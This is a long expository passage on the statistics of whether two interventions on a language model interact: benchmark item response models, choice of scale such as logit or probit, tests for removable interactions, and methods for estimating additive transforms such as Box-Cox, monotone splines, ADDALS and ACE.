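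The choice between the one-parameter and two-parameter models can affect the contrast, because it changes how much each question counts. Under the one-parameter (Rasch) model, estimated ability depends only on the number of correct answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that the two-parameter estimate follows an average that gives more weight to discriminating items. They fitted the two-parameter model separately to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The mean discrimination was 1.93 in high school government and politics but 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of 270 items had no discrimination. With those item properties held fixed, an intervention that taught a language model to solve just those 121 problems would leave its estimated ability in mathematics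 unchanged.

**Answer probabilities.** Evaluators can often read off the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option, or have the model try the same question many times. Both give more information than a single right-or-wrong mark. Truong and colleagues fit the response curves directly to these probabilities. In their simulation with 100 questions, two test takers were enough for a reliable calibration, while right-or-wrong answers required 30 to 60 times as many. But the simulated probabilities followed the logistic curve with random errors of only about one percentage point. The simulation therefore shows that precision improves when the curve is right, but doesn't test whether the curve is right for real models.

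Takayama and Shimizu combine probabilities with right-or-wrong marks so that models whose probabilities are unavailable can be placed on the same scale. Their method requires the two measures to have the same expected value, but they found that this doesn't hold in real data. For 22 models that appeared on two public leaderboards, estimated abilities tended to be higher on the leaderboard that recorded right-or-wrong answers than on the one that recorded probabilities. Much of the gap probably comes from how models choose. If a model gives the correct option 40% and three wrong ones 20% each, it scores 0.4 when measured by probability, but gets full marks for a right answer if it always picks the likeliest option. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into choices by that rule, average accuracy on the two leaderboards became much closer. Because probabilities and choices have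 different response curves, a team should score all four cells in the same way and name the measure in advance.

**Models that suit particular items.** The Rasch model implies that a stronger language model is more likely to answer any given item correctly. Luo and colleagues relax this by placing language models and items on a shared two-dimensional map and subtracting the distance between them from the logit. A model close to an item does better on it than its overall ability would predict. They call this a model–item interaction. It differs from an interaction between two interventions, although an intervention could well move a model on the map.

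The map reflected the answer key as well as the subject matter, with "Yes" items gathering in one region and "No" items in another. The researchers then added terms for each model's tendency to do well on items with a particular correct answer. Two of the models had 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 items only one was right. When the researchers removed the estimated answer tendency from the scores, one model moved from 396th place to 814th and the other from 344th to 97th. An interaction contrast computed from such scores could change just as much. If intervention A mainly taught a model to say "No" more often, the team would have to decide whether that counts as part of the effect.

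A more flexible model can predict answers better without providing a better scale. Luo and colleagues found that adding the map improved predictions of held-out answers. But in a separate test with 17 models, they compared rankings based on option labels (A, B, C) with a ranking based on the full text of the options, and adjusting for label preferences reduced the correlation from 0.98 to 0.88. They conclude that preferring one ranking requires a stated target for the evaluation. The same applies to preferring one interaction contrast.

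### Indices that join many benchmarks

An index that combines benchmarks uses the same logic but treats each benchmark as a single item. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, is based on the curves that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores.

Such an index can show whether contrasts from different benchmarks are compatible. In the first section's example, a contrast of zero on a joint scale would explain both the apparent redundancy on the easier test and the apparent synergy on the harder one. An index can also still distinguish models when one benchmark nears its ceiling, as long as the collection includes harder ones. Estimates for the hardest benchmarks need some caution because few models have done well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

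It is harder to use the index to settle whether the interventions interact in any deeper sense. The index assumes the S-curve, and because it uses benchmark averages, the two-item problem remains within every benchmark. Its results also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so an intervention that improves only coding would raise the index more if it included more coding tests. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

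*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford thesis, reports that when researchers extract common factors from many benchmark results, the dominant factor is often a proxy for model size. A new optimiser or safety stage usually leaves the size unchanged, so there is little reason to expect its effects to follow the pattern of differences between large and small models.

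The index's limited precision also makes it harder to compare interventions. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier models improve by about 0.55 units a year and found the top ten models within roughly 0.2 units of each other. Most single interventions probably move a model by much less than a year of progress. Among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. That is enough to compare generations of models, but the unexplained variation could easily hide a contrast between four similar models.

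### Is the logit just another assumption?

The choice of the logit is also partly arbitrary, since nothing in probability theory requires abilities or interventions to add in logits. If a model misbehaves whenever some internal pressure exceeds a threshold, and that pressure varies between conversations along a bell curve, the matching transform is the probit (the inverse of the normal distribution). In the misbehaviour example, B weakens A by 18% on the logit scale and by 34% on the probit scale. If A and B are filters, the right transform is the logarithm, and B doesn't weaken A at all.

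These assumptions lead to different predictions, so the team can test them. One test is to apply A alone to prompts on which the untreated model misbehaves far more often, say 90% of the time. If A acts as a filter that catches three quarters of failures, the rate would fall to 22.5%. If A divides the odds by six, the rate would fall only to 60%, and the probit also predicts 60%. A result near 60% would therefore be evidence against the filter, but it would not distinguish the logit from the probit, which differ mainly at extreme rates. The test assumes that A works equally well on the original and new prompts, so several sets with different base rates would give better evidence than one.

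Item-level data allow a broader check. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), Perline, Wright and Wainer started from the idea that some monotone transform of the probability of success equals the person's ability plus the item's easiness. The theory doesn't specify the transform, which could be, for example, the logit or the probit. They used a program to find the monotone transform that makes the data as close to additive as possible, and compared the result with the logit. The program reports the remaining misfit as "stress", which is 0% for perfect additivity.

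They tried this on two data sets. The stress was 9.5% for an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits, and 27.1% for nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released American prisoners, such as whether they had a job. The program's author had suggested in a related setting that 20% already indicates a poor fit. In both cases, the abilities from the best transform correlated at 0.99 or higher with those from the logit. The logit did about as well as any other scale on both data sets, but for the prisoners no scale made ability and easiness add up well. A poor fit on the logit scale may therefore mean either that another scale would fit better or that no scale would fit well.

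A single measure of overall fit can miss such problems. For the prisoners, the usual statistic looked fine, but six of the nine items failed a test of whether their difficulty stayed the same at different levels of ability. A team can run this check on language models by estimating item difficulties once from weak models and once from strong ones. If the logit is the right scale, the gaps between item difficulties will be the same in both sets, apart from noise. If the gaps shrink or widen steadily as models improve, the scale is curved. The check also requires the items to measure one ability. In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU data, a single component accounted for 64% of the variation among items in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra, so a single ability scale is much easier to defend for psychology.

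Training compute provides an outside comparison for the latent scale. Truong and colleagues found that estimated ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their index. This gives the scale a practical meaning, because equal steps correspond to roughly equal multiples of compute, the idea behind "compute-equivalent gain". The relationship varies between model families, however. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that ten times as much compute adds about 0.46 units for LLaMA 2 and 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1. The index may compress gains among stronger models, or the newer training recipe may benefit less from compute. Ho and colleagues have no explanation for the difference and are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure.

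Even strong evidence that the logit is a good scale of ability wouldn't imply that the effects of interventions add on it. Ability and item difficulty may add in logits while one intervention undoes half of the other's effect. Similarly, two heaters may warm a room by less than the sum of their separate effects, even when the thermometer is accurate. This helps a team that wants to detect real interactions, because it can use evidence about items to support the scale without assuming whether A and B interact. A transform fitted to the intervention scores lacks this independence, and with only four cells it could make almost any removable interaction disappear.

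## Checking whether any rescaling could remove the interaction

A team doesn't have to justify its choice of scale if its conclusion holds on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The team can check this from the ranking of the cells alone, without knowing the response curve.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the case for this check in memory research. He imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops further in the second condition. Most researchers would conclude that people forget faster in that condition, but this conclusion depends on how the quality of a memory translates into a probability of recall. Loftus drew four increasing curves that could relate the two. On two of them, quality also drops further in the second condition, but on another it drops equally in both, and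 on the last it drops further in the first. On any increasing curve, memories get worse with time and are better in the first condition, because such curves preserve the order of the scores.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use a similar example, in which people study words once or five times and recall them after a short or a long delay. For illustration, they assume that

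recall = 1 − exp(−(m/50)⁶)

where m is the amount of information in memory. If recall falls from 99% to 69% after heavy study and from 60% to 30% after light study, the delay seems to do equal damage. On this curve, though, the first drop is a loss of 13.2 units of information and the second a loss of only 7.2. Equal losses of information can also look unequal. Losing 20 units takes recall from almost 100% to 95% for people who start with 80 units, and from 95% to 23% for people who start with 60.

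Few psychologists seemed to know that rescaling can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues asked 100 students and faculty members to judge conclusions drawn from plotted results, and only four recognised the removable interaction. None of 14 popular undergraduate statistics textbooks mentioned the issue. In the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, the team found 66 significant 2×2 interactions. They classed four as non-removable, 20 as removable and 42 as borderline cases in which two cells were equal, although about half of these classifications relied on looking at the plots.

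### The rule for a 2×2 table

If each intervention moves the score in the same direction whether or not the other is present, some monotone transform makes the table additive. To prove this, suppose that A and B both raise the score in either case, and that B alone scores at least as high as A alone (if not, swap their names). Then

y₀₀ < y₁₀ ≤ y₀₁ < y₁₁

Without B, A takes the score from y₀₀ to y₁₀. With B, it takes the score from y₀₁ to y₁₁. These ranges don't overlap, so we can stretch or squeeze the upper one without touching the lower one. We leave every score up to y₀₁ as it is and multiply distances above y₀₁ by

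k = (y₁₀ − y₀₀) / (y₁₁ − y₀₁)

Both gains are positive, so k is positive and the scores stay in order. On the new scale, A adds y₁₀ − y₀₀ in both cases, so the contrast is zero. If an intervention lowers the score in both cases, we can swap its "on" and "off" labels and use the same proof.

Conversely, if an intervention helps in one case and hurts in the other, no rescaling can remove the interaction, as explained in the first section.

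In the 70% example, the table becomes additive if we use the logit scale or if we stretch everything above 91.3% (the score with either intervention alone) by a factor of 3.2. The stretched scale is not a plausible measure of ability. An interaction is removable if any additive scale exists, so a team needs more data to estimate which scale is plausible.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, give an equivalent rule, which is that the interaction is removable when it is the smallest of the three effects in the table. The effects must be in matching units. Let M be the main effect of A. The effects of A with and without B lie I/2 on either side of it:

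effect of A without B = M − I/2
effect of A with B = M + I/2

They have the same sign exactly when I/2 is smaller in size than M. The same argument applies to B, so I/2 must be smaller in size than both main effects.

It is easy to forget to halve the interaction contrast before comparing it with the main effects. In the 70% example, both main effects are 14.0 points and half the contrast is 7.3, so the interaction is removable. A team that compared 14.0 with the full contrast of 14.6 would wrongly conclude that it is not. Analysts can make a similar mistake with regression output if they code "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, because the coefficients for A and B then measure the effect of each intervention without the other. On the harder test, those coefficients are 14.1 and the interaction coefficient is 18.2, so the interaction looks like the largest effect. In matching units, the main effects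 are 23.2 and the interaction is 9.1.

Garcia-Marques and colleagues show that rescaling can also remove a main effect if it is smaller than the other main effect and the interaction. In one of their tables, relabelled here, the scores are 16 with neither intervention, 1 with A, 4 with B and 4 with both. B seems to lower the average score from 8.5 to 4. After a base-2 logarithm, the scores are 4, 0, 2 and 2, and the average is 2 with or without B. When two interventions interact strongly, whether one of them helps or harms on average may depend on the scale.

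Knowing the general shape of the response curve rules out some rescalings. Loftus points out that a curve that flattens over the whole range of the scores can't make additive effects look superadditive. So if all four scores are on the flattening part of the curve (above 50% on the plain logistic), a superadditive contrast implies a superadditive effect on the latent scale too.

### When B adds nothing after A

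Suppose a model scores 60% with neither intervention, 75% with B, 95% with A and 95% with both. B adds 15 points alone and nothing after A. A strictly increasing transform can't separate equal scores or merge unequal ones, so B would still have an effect alone and none after A. The interaction is therefore non-removable in theory, but Wagenmakers and colleagues call it "borderline nonremovable" because it depends on an exact tie. If the score with both were 95.1%, the interaction would be removable, and if it were 94.9%, B would lower the score after A.

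A ceiling can make B appear to have no effect on a model that already has A. If faulty answer keys cap scores at 95%, a model with A may already score 95%, and any further improvement from B won't change its score. The argument about strictly increasing transforms then fails, because the response curve is flat at the ceiling.

Scores can also tie a little below the ceiling. Suppose A adds 4 logits, B adds 0.7, and the two together add 4.7. B then raises an untreated model from 60.0% to 75.1%, but raises a model that already has A from 98.8% to 99.4%. On a test of 500 questions, the second gain is about three questions, which is roughly its standard error, so an exact tie or even a small drop would not be surprising.

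A non-significant gain is therefore poor evidence that B adds nothing. The team needs to use a test on which models trained with A score well below the ceiling, and to get a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any gain that would matter.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also recommend matching the groups so that they start from the same score. A team could train a model without B for longer until it scores as high as the model with B, and then apply A to both. If A's effect adds to that of the earlier training on some scale, the two models should end with the same score. If the model with B starts slightly behind and finishes clearly ahead, the interaction is non-removable, and the team doesn't have to prove that the starting scores were equal. But the extra training is also an intervention, so the difference could come from its interaction with A rather than from B's.

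### Larger designs

Adding a third intervention, C, allows a stricter check. If A alone scores higher than B alone, A must have the larger effect on any additive scale, so A with C must also score higher than B with C. Consider these scores:

| | C off | C on |
|---|---|---|
| A on, B off | 60% | 70% |
| A off, B on | 57% | 74% |

Rescaling may be unable to remove every interaction among three interventions, even when each pair's interaction looks removable by itself. Suppose A, B and C each raise the score in every combination, but A gives a higher score than B without C and a lower score than B with C. No monotone transform can remove this reversal, so C must alter the effect of A, of B or of both. The check needs only four cells (A, B, A with C, and B with C) because it is the 2×2 rule with the choice between A and B as one of the factors.

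If the three interventions help in every combination and no scores tie, running this check on each of the three pairs is enough. If we label the interventions A, B and C from smallest effect to largest, the rankings fix the order of all eight cells, except for whether C alone scores higher than A and B together. An additive scale exists either way, because effects of 1, 2 and 4 fit if C alone scores higher, and effects of 3, 4 and 5 fit if it scores lower.

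A team can also vary the amount of an intervention, such as the quantity of new data. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest using four levels of one factor and two of the other. They argue that if the score rises in a straight line at both levels of the second factor, but more steeply at one, the scale is unlikely to explain the interaction. Their argument depends on the curve they assume. For example, scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 without B and 20, 40, 60 and 80 with B form two such lines, and taking logarithms makes them exactly parallel. If B is only on or off and more of A always helps, extra levels of A can't rule out an additive scale unless the effect of B changes direction.

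When both interventions have three levels, a further condition applies, called double cancellation. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced it in 1964 as part of their theory of conjoint measurement, which derives scales from the ordering of combined effects. The numbers below come from Loftus and are labeled here with amounts of A and B.

| | No A | Half of A | All of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B | 10% | 35% | 40% |
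| Half of B | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| All of B | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Half of B alone scores higher than half of A alone (45% against 35%), so on an additive scale the first half of B is worth more than the first half of A. All of B with half of A scores higher than all of A with half of B (70% against 65%), so the second half of B is also worth more than the second half of A. An additive scale therefore requires all of B alone to score higher than all of A alone, and it does (50% against 40%). One additive scale that fits gives half and all of A the values 2 and 3, and half and all of B the values 4 and 6. The nine sums have the same order as the nine scores, including the tie at 50%.

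In Loftus's failing table, the score for all of A without B is 55% instead of 40%. More of either intervention still raises the score everywhere, so every 2×2 part of the table passes. But the score is now higher for all of A alone than for all of B alone. This contradicts the two comparisons of halves, so no monotone transform can make the table additive.

Passing the double cancellation test is only weak evidence of additivity. If more of either intervention always helps, nine cells can be ranked without ties in 42 ways, and 36 of those rankings pass.

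For a design of any size, a computer can do the check as a set of linear inequalities. Give each intervention, or each level above zero, an unknown effect, and let S be the sum of the effects present in a cell. Whenever cell i scores higher than cell j, require

S(i) − S(j) ≥ 1

The 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying all the effects by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Only neighbours in the ranking need to be compared, so eight cells without ties need seven inequalities. A linear-programming solver either finds effects that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. For the text-message trial from the first section (41% abstinent with neither kind of message, 43% with either one alone, 31% with both), the inequalities require a ≥ 1, b ≥ 1 and a + b ≤ −1, which is impossible.

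### Allowing for noise

The inequalities make no allowance for differences between scores that are due to chance. *ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024) provides software for right-or-wrong answers that tests double cancellation, and the simpler requirement of a consistent order, while allowing for measurement error. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2026; first online in 2024) presents a test for removable interactions. Dunn and Anderson argue that researchers made little use of Loftus's ideas because no statistical procedure existed for applying them.

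The null hypothesis is that the expected score in each cell equals f(S), where S is again a sum of separate effects and f is some increasing function that analysts don't have to specify. They can test this hypothesis by finding the expected scores that satisfy it and lie closest to the data. For each ranking of the cells that additive effects allow, they adjust the observed scores as little as possible to fit that ranking, giving more weight to precise scores than to noisy ones. They then keep the ranking that needs the least adjustment.

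The remaining distance between the data and the fitted scores is the misfit. Noise alone produces some misfit, so the analysts simulate many data sets from the fitted scores and fit each one the same way. The p-value is the proportion of simulated data sets whose misfit is at least as large as the real data's.

In the text-message trial, this method measures how easily noise could explain the small gains. The closest permitted pattern has the first three groups equal at 42.3% and the group with both kinds of message at 31%. This pattern differs from the observed rates by at most 1.3 points, while each rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Noise would produce a misfit that large about 40% of the time. An ordinary test of whether the −14-point contrast is zero gives a p-value of about 0.01. The trial is therefore fair evidence of an interaction in percentage points, but gives almost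 no evidence that the interaction is non-removable.

A high p-value may just mean that the experiment was small. In a 2×2 design where each intervention truly helps with or without the other, even a larger sample won't lead to a rejection, because some rescaling always makes the effects additive.

Even a convincing rejection depends on the assumption that the score reflects a single latent quantity. An untreated model gets 50% in each half of the algebra and geometry test from the previous section. Suppose A adds 2 logits in algebra and subtracts 1 in geometry, B adds 4 logits in algebra only, and all effects add in logits within each subject. Alone, A raises the overall score from 50.0% to 57.5%. With B in place, A lowers the score from 74.1% to 63.3%, because algebra has almost no room to improve and A still harms geometry. No transform of the overall score can remove this reversal, though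 separate scores for the two subjects would explain it. Interventions that improve one ability and harm another are common enough that a team should look at the parts of a benchmark before interpreting a reversal.

### Removable interactions that are real

An interaction that a transform can remove may still be real. In 1974, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how likeable someone described by two adjectives would be. If impressions were additive, replacing one adjective with a better one would raise the rating by the same amount whatever the other adjective was. But the replacement made less difference when the other adjective was unfavourable. A better adjective still raised the rating in every case, so a transform could remove the interaction, which might have arisen only because people used the rating scale unevenly.

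Birnbaum therefore also had people rate how much more likeable one person was than another. If impressions are additive, changing an adjective that two people share doesn't change the difference between them. An uneven rating scale may distort the rated differences, but equal differences still get equal ratings. People rated the differences as smaller when the shared adjective was unfavourable. This is good evidence that the interaction was in the impressions themselves, provided people judge differences by something like subtraction.

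Teams that train language models can apply the idea by having judges compare answers from two models. Suppose the model with A beats the untreated model in 70% of comparisons, while the model with both interventions beats the model with B in only 58%. If win rates depend only on the distance between two models on some latent scale, then B shrinks A's effect, whatever curve turns distances into win rates. The assumption is partly testable, because it implies that A shrinks B's effect by the same distance. The model with B should therefore beat the untreated model more often than the model with both beats the model with A. But judges who can't distinguish two very good answers would produce the same pattern, so the questions must be hard enough for the best model to make visible mistakes.

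An interaction can also be real at one stage of a causal chain and absent at an earlier one. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine amateur runners who register for a race either early or late and train either alone or with a friend. Early registration adds two training runs a week and a friend adds one, so the effects on training are additive. Race times are 30 minutes with neither, 25 with a friend, 23 with early registration and 22 with both. Because extra training brings diminishing returns, a friend cuts five minutes from late registrants' times but only one from early registrants'. The clock is accurate, so the interaction in race times is real even though there is none in training. Similarly, two data sets might each supply a fixed number of useful examples while the model gains less ability from each further example. Anyone claiming that the data sets interact should therefore specify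 whether they mean in their effect on ability or on the supply of useful examples.

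## Estimating the scale on which effects add

A team with no reason to choose logits in advance can estimate a scale from its own scores. It specifies a set of allowed transforms, and a program searches the set for the one that makes the separate effects most nearly additive. The set can be as small as the powers of the score or as large as every order-preserving transform. A larger set is more likely to include the right scale, but it also gives the program more ways to remove a real interaction.

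In the example below, the effects of three interventions add exactly in logits. A adds 1.0, B adds 1.5 and C adds 0.8 to the untreated model's starting value of 0.4.

| Cell | Position in logits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| C | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| A | 1.4 | 80.2% |
| B | 1.9 | 87.0% |
| A and C | 2.2 | 90.0% |
| B and C | 2.7 | 93.7% |
| A and B | 2.9 | 94.8% |
| All three | 3.7 | 97.6% |

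A real team would see only the scores. In percentage points, each pair looks redundant when the third intervention is off, with contrasts of −12.6 for A and B, −10.3 for B and C, and −7.2 for A and C. The scores contain no noise, so any error a method makes here isn't due to a small sample.

### Tukey's test

If a curved scale causes the interactions, the contrast for each pair should be roughly proportional to the product of the two effects, as the curvature rule implies. A real interaction between A and B needn't affect the contrasts for other pairs. In 1949 the statistician John Tukey devised a test based on this difference.

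In the example, the main effects are 11.3 points for A, 16.5 for B and 9.1 for C. The contrasts, averaged over the third intervention, are −10.9 for A and B, −8.6 for B and C, and −5.5 for A and C. Dividing each contrast by the product of its two main effects gives −0.058, −0.058 and −0.054. These ratios are nearly equal, which suggests that a single curve accounts for all three contrasts.

To carry out the test formally, the team fits an additive model and then tries to explain what is left over in each cell with one extra term:

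leftover ≈ k(αβ + αγ + βγ)/m

Here m is the mean score, and α, β and γ are the amounts by which A, B and C move the cell above or below the mean. The test compares the variation that k explains with the variation that remains. It is called the test of one degree of freedom for non-additivity because k is a single number. In the example, k is −4.9, and the term containing k accounts for 98.8% of the squared departure from additivity.

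If effects add once the scores are raised to some power, that power is approximately 1 − k, which is 5.9 here. Raising the scores to about the sixth power stretches the top of the range, where the percentage scale is compressed.

Tukey's test doesn't help with a 2×2 table, which has only one contrast and one product, so k always fits perfectly. A real interaction can also produce the same pattern as a curved scale. If training on three data sets improves overlapping skills, the larger ones may overlap more, and their contrasts could follow the products as closely as these do.

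### Box and Cox's powers

In 1964, George Box and David Cox published a method for estimating from the data which power transformation to apply to the scores. Their transform is (y^λ − 1)/λ, or the logarithm of y when λ is zero. For each candidate λ, software transforms the scores, multiplies them by a constant that makes the squared errors comparable across powers, and fits an additive model. It then selects the λ with the smallest total squared error. The output is the estimated power, its confidence interval and the estimated effects on the transformed scale.

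For the eight scores, the best power is 6.1, close to Tukey's suggestion, and it leaves about 9% of the original squared misfit. This remainder is a false three-way interaction. When the scores are expressed as proportions and raised to the sixth power, the interaction contrast for A and B is +0.07 without C and −0.14 with it. For comparison, A alone adds 0.22. A team might wrongly conclude that A and B are synergistic without C but redundant when C is present.

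The correlation between the transformed scores and the additive fit is nonetheless 0.994. Norman Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, warned against relying on such correlations as evidence that effects add. He reanalysed five perception experiments in which tests had shown that the effects did not add. Additive models still gave correlations between 0.964 and 0.9997, because any plausible model predicts high responses to strong stimuli and low responses to weak ones. The size and pattern of the residuals are more informative.

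Results from the power family also depend on whether the team analyses success rates or failure rates. For failure rates (40.1% for the untreated model, 2.4% with all three), the best power is 0.15, and only 0.2% of the squared misfit remains. Near the ceiling, the logit behaves almost like the logarithm of the failure rate, which corresponds to a power of zero. No power of the success rate comes as close. A team should therefore try powers of both rates.

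Box and Cox's criterion selects λ for normal errors of equal variance as well as for additive effects. With many repeated runs per cell, the shape of the noise can therefore move the estimate of λ away from the value at which effects add. The units of the estimated effects also change with λ, so ratios such as B's effect divided by A's are easier to compare between fits.

### Polynomials and monotone splines

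A power curve bends in only one direction, but a rating scale can bend in both. Bogartz and Wackwitz (1970), in *Transforming response measures to remove interactions or other sources of variance*, describe one that compresses both ends of the hidden scale. The hidden means are 11, 13 and 15 at one level of a factor and 13, 15 and 17 at the other. The corresponding ratings are 11, 13 and 23 at the first level and 13, 23 and 29 at the second. A constant effect of 2 therefore appears as 2, 10 and 6.

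One method replaces the score S with S + a₂S² + a₃S³ + …, choosing the coefficients to shrink the interactions that the analyst selects. It adds terms until those interactions account for a small enough share of the systematic variation. The polynomial can fit curves with several bends, but it can also turn downwards, which would rank some better scores below worse ones.

Monotone splines avoid the downturn. The program divides the range of scores at a few points, called knots, and builds the curve as a weighted sum of smooth pieces that never fall, with every weight zero or more. It estimates the effects while holding the curve fixed, then adjusts the weights while holding the effects fixed, and repeats until neither changes. The team can then plot the resulting smooth scale against the raw scores.

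The most common mistake is to use too many knots for the number of cells. In the eight-cell table, an additive model estimates four parameters, a baseline and three effects, which leaves four degrees of freedom to test the fit. A quadratic spline with three knots has five weights. One only sets the unit, but the other four can bend the curve, so they match the four remaining degrees of freedom.

The degrees of freedom a spline uses are also hard to count, because the requirement that the curve never fall may set some weights to zero. SAS's *Hypothesis Tests with Monotonicity Constraints*, part of the manual for a statistics package, therefore reports two p-values, one based on a liberal count and one on a conservative count. In an example with 20 observations and three splines, the liberal count gives the model 8 degrees of freedom and the conservative count gives it 15, so the true p-value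 lies between 0.8462 and 0.9997. The splines in that example transform the predictors, but the counting problem is the same when a spline transforms the score.

### Any increasing curve

In 1965, Kruskal, in *Analysis of factorial experiments by estimating monotone transformations of the data*, dropped the requirement of a smooth curve. His objective was to find, among all monotone transforms, the one that leaves the smallest squared residuals once the model's effects have been removed. Kruskal's own program moved towards the solution by a gradient method. De Leeuw, Young and Takane (1976), in *Additive structure in qualitative data*, introduced a version called ADDALS that is easier to follow because it alternates between two simple fits:

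1. Take the raw scores as the first transformed scores.
2. Fit an additive model to the transformed scores.
3. Move each transformed score as close as possible to its fitted value while keeping the cells in their original order. If two neighbouring cells have fitted values of 80 and 78 but the scores rank them the other way round, both receive 79.
4. Rescale the results to a fixed spread, because shrinking every value to zero would otherwise count as a perfect fit.
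5. Return to step 2 until the values stop changing.

Step 3 is called monotone regression. The program outputs a new value for each cell, the estimated effects, and a measure of the remaining misfit (Kruskal's "stress").

In the eight-cell example, the program needs only one round. The additive fit to the raw scores gives 66.6, 75.6, 77.9, 83.1, 86.9, 92.2, 94.4 and 103.5. These values are in the same order as the raw scores, so monotone regression leaves them unchanged and the misfit falls to zero. On the resulting scale, B's effect is 1.46 times A's and C's is 0.80 times A's.

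These ratios happen to be close to the true ones, 1.5 and 0.8, but they are just the ratios of the main effects in percentage points. If the program starts from the ranks 1 to 8 instead, it again fits perfectly after one round, but with ratios of 1.4 and 0.6. Young (1981), in *Quantitative analysis of qualitative data*, warns that the starting values alone determine which solution such programs reach, and that two starts can give radically different results. A better search wouldn't help here, because both solutions fit perfectly.

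The order of the scores doesn't contain enough information to choose between them. Writing a, b and c for the effects, additivity and the order of the eight cells imply only that

c < a < b < a + c

B's effect can therefore be anywhere between one and two times A's. Effects of 10, 11 and 2 for A, B and C reproduce the order, and so do effects of 10, 19 and 9.5. C's effect is a fifth of A's in the first set and almost equal to A's in the second.

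### Why a perfect fit may mean nothing

For any 2×2 table without reversals, some increasing transform makes the effects additive, as shown in the previous section, and ADDALS finds one in a single round. Both main effects are positive, and the additive fit keeps the difference between "A only" and "B only" the same as in the raw scores, so the fitted values are in the same order as the raw scores. An increasing transform can therefore match them exactly. For the table with scores of 70, 91.3, 91.3 and 97.9%, the fitted values are 73.7, 87.6, 87.6 and 101.6. ADDALS would make this table additive even if B really did remove two thirds of A's benefit.

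A free transform can even hide a reversal if it may give equal values to unequal scores. Birnbaum (1982), in *On rescaling data to fit the model*, gives an invented example with four levels of one factor and two of another:

| | Raw, column 1 | Raw, column 2 | Rescaled, column 1 | Rescaled, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
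| Row 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

In the raw data, row 3 is higher than row 2 in column 1 but lower in column 2, so no strictly increasing transform can make the table additive. The program assigns one value to both 5 and 6, and another to both 7 and 8. This removes the reversal by making rows 2 and 3 identical, and the rescaled table is perfectly additive.

A transform with flat stretches can also erase an intervention's effect. Suppose the model with A and C had scored 86% instead of 90%. Every model with B would then have scored higher than every model without it. If a transform gave 1 to all scores above 86% and 0 to the rest, the transformed scores would be perfectly additive, with an effect of 1 for B and none for A or C. A team can detect such transforms by plotting the transformed scores against the raw ones. Long flat stretches and sudden steps are warning signs, as is a transformed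 table with far fewer distinct values than the original.

### What narrows the range

**Smooth curves** narrow the range of possible ratios between B's effect and A's by ruling out most spacings of the scores. For the eight scores, order alone allowed B's effect to be anywhere from 1 to 2 times A's. The best power of the success rate makes it 1.61 times, and the best power of the failure rate makes it 1.52. This extra precision is only as reliable as the assumption that the curve is smooth.

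By testing more doses, the team can replace part of the assumption with data. Suppose a small dose of C is worth 0.2 logits, although the team doesn't know this. The team finds the dose of A that scores the same as the small dose of C, and calls its effect one unit. It then finds a larger dose of A that, by itself, scores the same as the one-unit dose of A combined with the small dose of C. If effects add on some scale, this larger dose is worth two units. By repeating this step, the team would find that the full dose of A is worth five units. The same procedure would place the full dose of B between seven and eight units, so B's effect is 1.4 to 1.6 times A's, whatever the shape of the curve. However, each match takes several training runs, and small errors accumulate from one match to the next.

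Ordinary grids of doses also help. Anderson describes a 5×5 perception experiment in which the ratings were already additive, and Kruskal's program could reconstruct them from the rank order of the cells alone. A larger design can also keep a monotone transform from making nonadditive data look additive. When Anderson applied the best monotone transform to judgments of the midpoint between two lengths, the correlation with the additive model reached 0.9997, but a small, systematic departure remained (p = 0.001).

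**More base models** make it possible to test the same interventions at other points on the curve. In the example, A raises the original model from 59.9% to 80.2%. If A has the same latent effect on a weaker base model that starts at −0.8 logits, it would raise that model from 31.0% to 55.0%, and any acceptable scale must make the two rises equal. A second base model adds eight scores and only one unknown, its starting position. But if A helps weaker models more, the program will hide the difference by changing the shape of the curve.

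### ACE and AVAS

Two later methods estimate smooth curves without a fixed formula. One is ACE (alternating conditional expectations), which Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman published in 1985. It transforms the score to correlate as strongly as possible with a sum of effects. ACE fits the effects to the current transformed scores, then smooths the fitted sums against the raw score. The new value for a raw score of 80% is therefore the average fitted sum among observations scoring about 80%. ACE standardises these values and repeats both steps. It produces a curve for the score and for any predictor with many levels, such as data quantity.

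In its basic form, ACE doesn't require the transformed score to rise with the raw score. With eight distinct scores and no smoothing, each average would contain a single cell, so ACE could set every cell's transformed score to its fitted value and report a perfect fit, even for a table with reversals. ACE therefore needs many observations at similar scores. With noisy data, its curve can also depend on which combinations the team ran, because ACE is designed to maximise a correlation, not to recover the response curve.

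Robert Tibshirani's AVAS (additivity and variance stabilisation), from 1988, keeps the additive step but chooses the score's curve to make the noise about equal at every level. It estimates how noisy the scores are at each level and stretches the scale where the noise is small, which always produces a rising curve.

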